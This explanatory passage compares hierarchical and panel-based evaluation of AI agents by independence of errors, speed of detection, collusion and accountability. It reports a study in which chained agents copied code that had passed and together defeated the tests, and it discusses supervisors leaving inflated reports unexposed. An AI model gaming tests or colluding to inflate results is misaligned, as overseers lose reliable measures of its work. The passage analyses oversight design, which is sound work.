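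Neither a hierarchy nor a panel guarantees independent errors. A hierarchy can use a different model at each level, and a panel of ten evaluators can consist of ten versions of the same model. The panel's advantage is that its members don't need to communicate. A level in a hierarchy has to take instructions from the level above, whereas a company can keep the panel's evaluators apart until they have all given their scores. The panel loses this advantage if the company shows evaluators one another's verdicts or lets them all see the same test results.

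Distributed arrangements should notice problems sooner but may take longer to fix them. If each observer has a 10% chance each week of spotting a hidden failure, one observer takes ten weeks on average to find it, while ten independent observers take about a week and a half. But once the head of a hierarchy knows about the failure, they can change the score for everyone with one decision. In a distributed arrangement, many parties may have to change together. Princeton's attempt to curb grade inflation alone shows how hard that can be, since each party loses by moving first. However, a bad score reaches everyone in a hierarchy just as quickly as a correction.

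Hierarchies and distributed systems are harder to compare on collusion. In a hierarchy, an agent may need the cooperation of only one supervisor, and a supervisor rewarded for its agents' reported results gains nothing by exposing an inflated report. Requiring ten separate evaluators to agree makes collusion more difficult, as does an auditor rewarded for catching errors. But agents can produce the same effect without conspiring. In Hu and colleagues' chains, each agent imitated code that had passed, and all the agents ended up defeating the tests in the same way.

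A hierarchy's clearest advantage, at least on paper, is accountability, because someone at the top chose the score and can be made to answer for it. In a distributed arrangement, ten agents can together exhaust a server's memory even though each passed its own tests, and nobody is responsible for the total. Such an arrangement therefore still needs someone with the authority to watch the combined result and intervene. That restores a little of the hierarchy, but this person can stop the agents without also setting the score they are all trying to raise.
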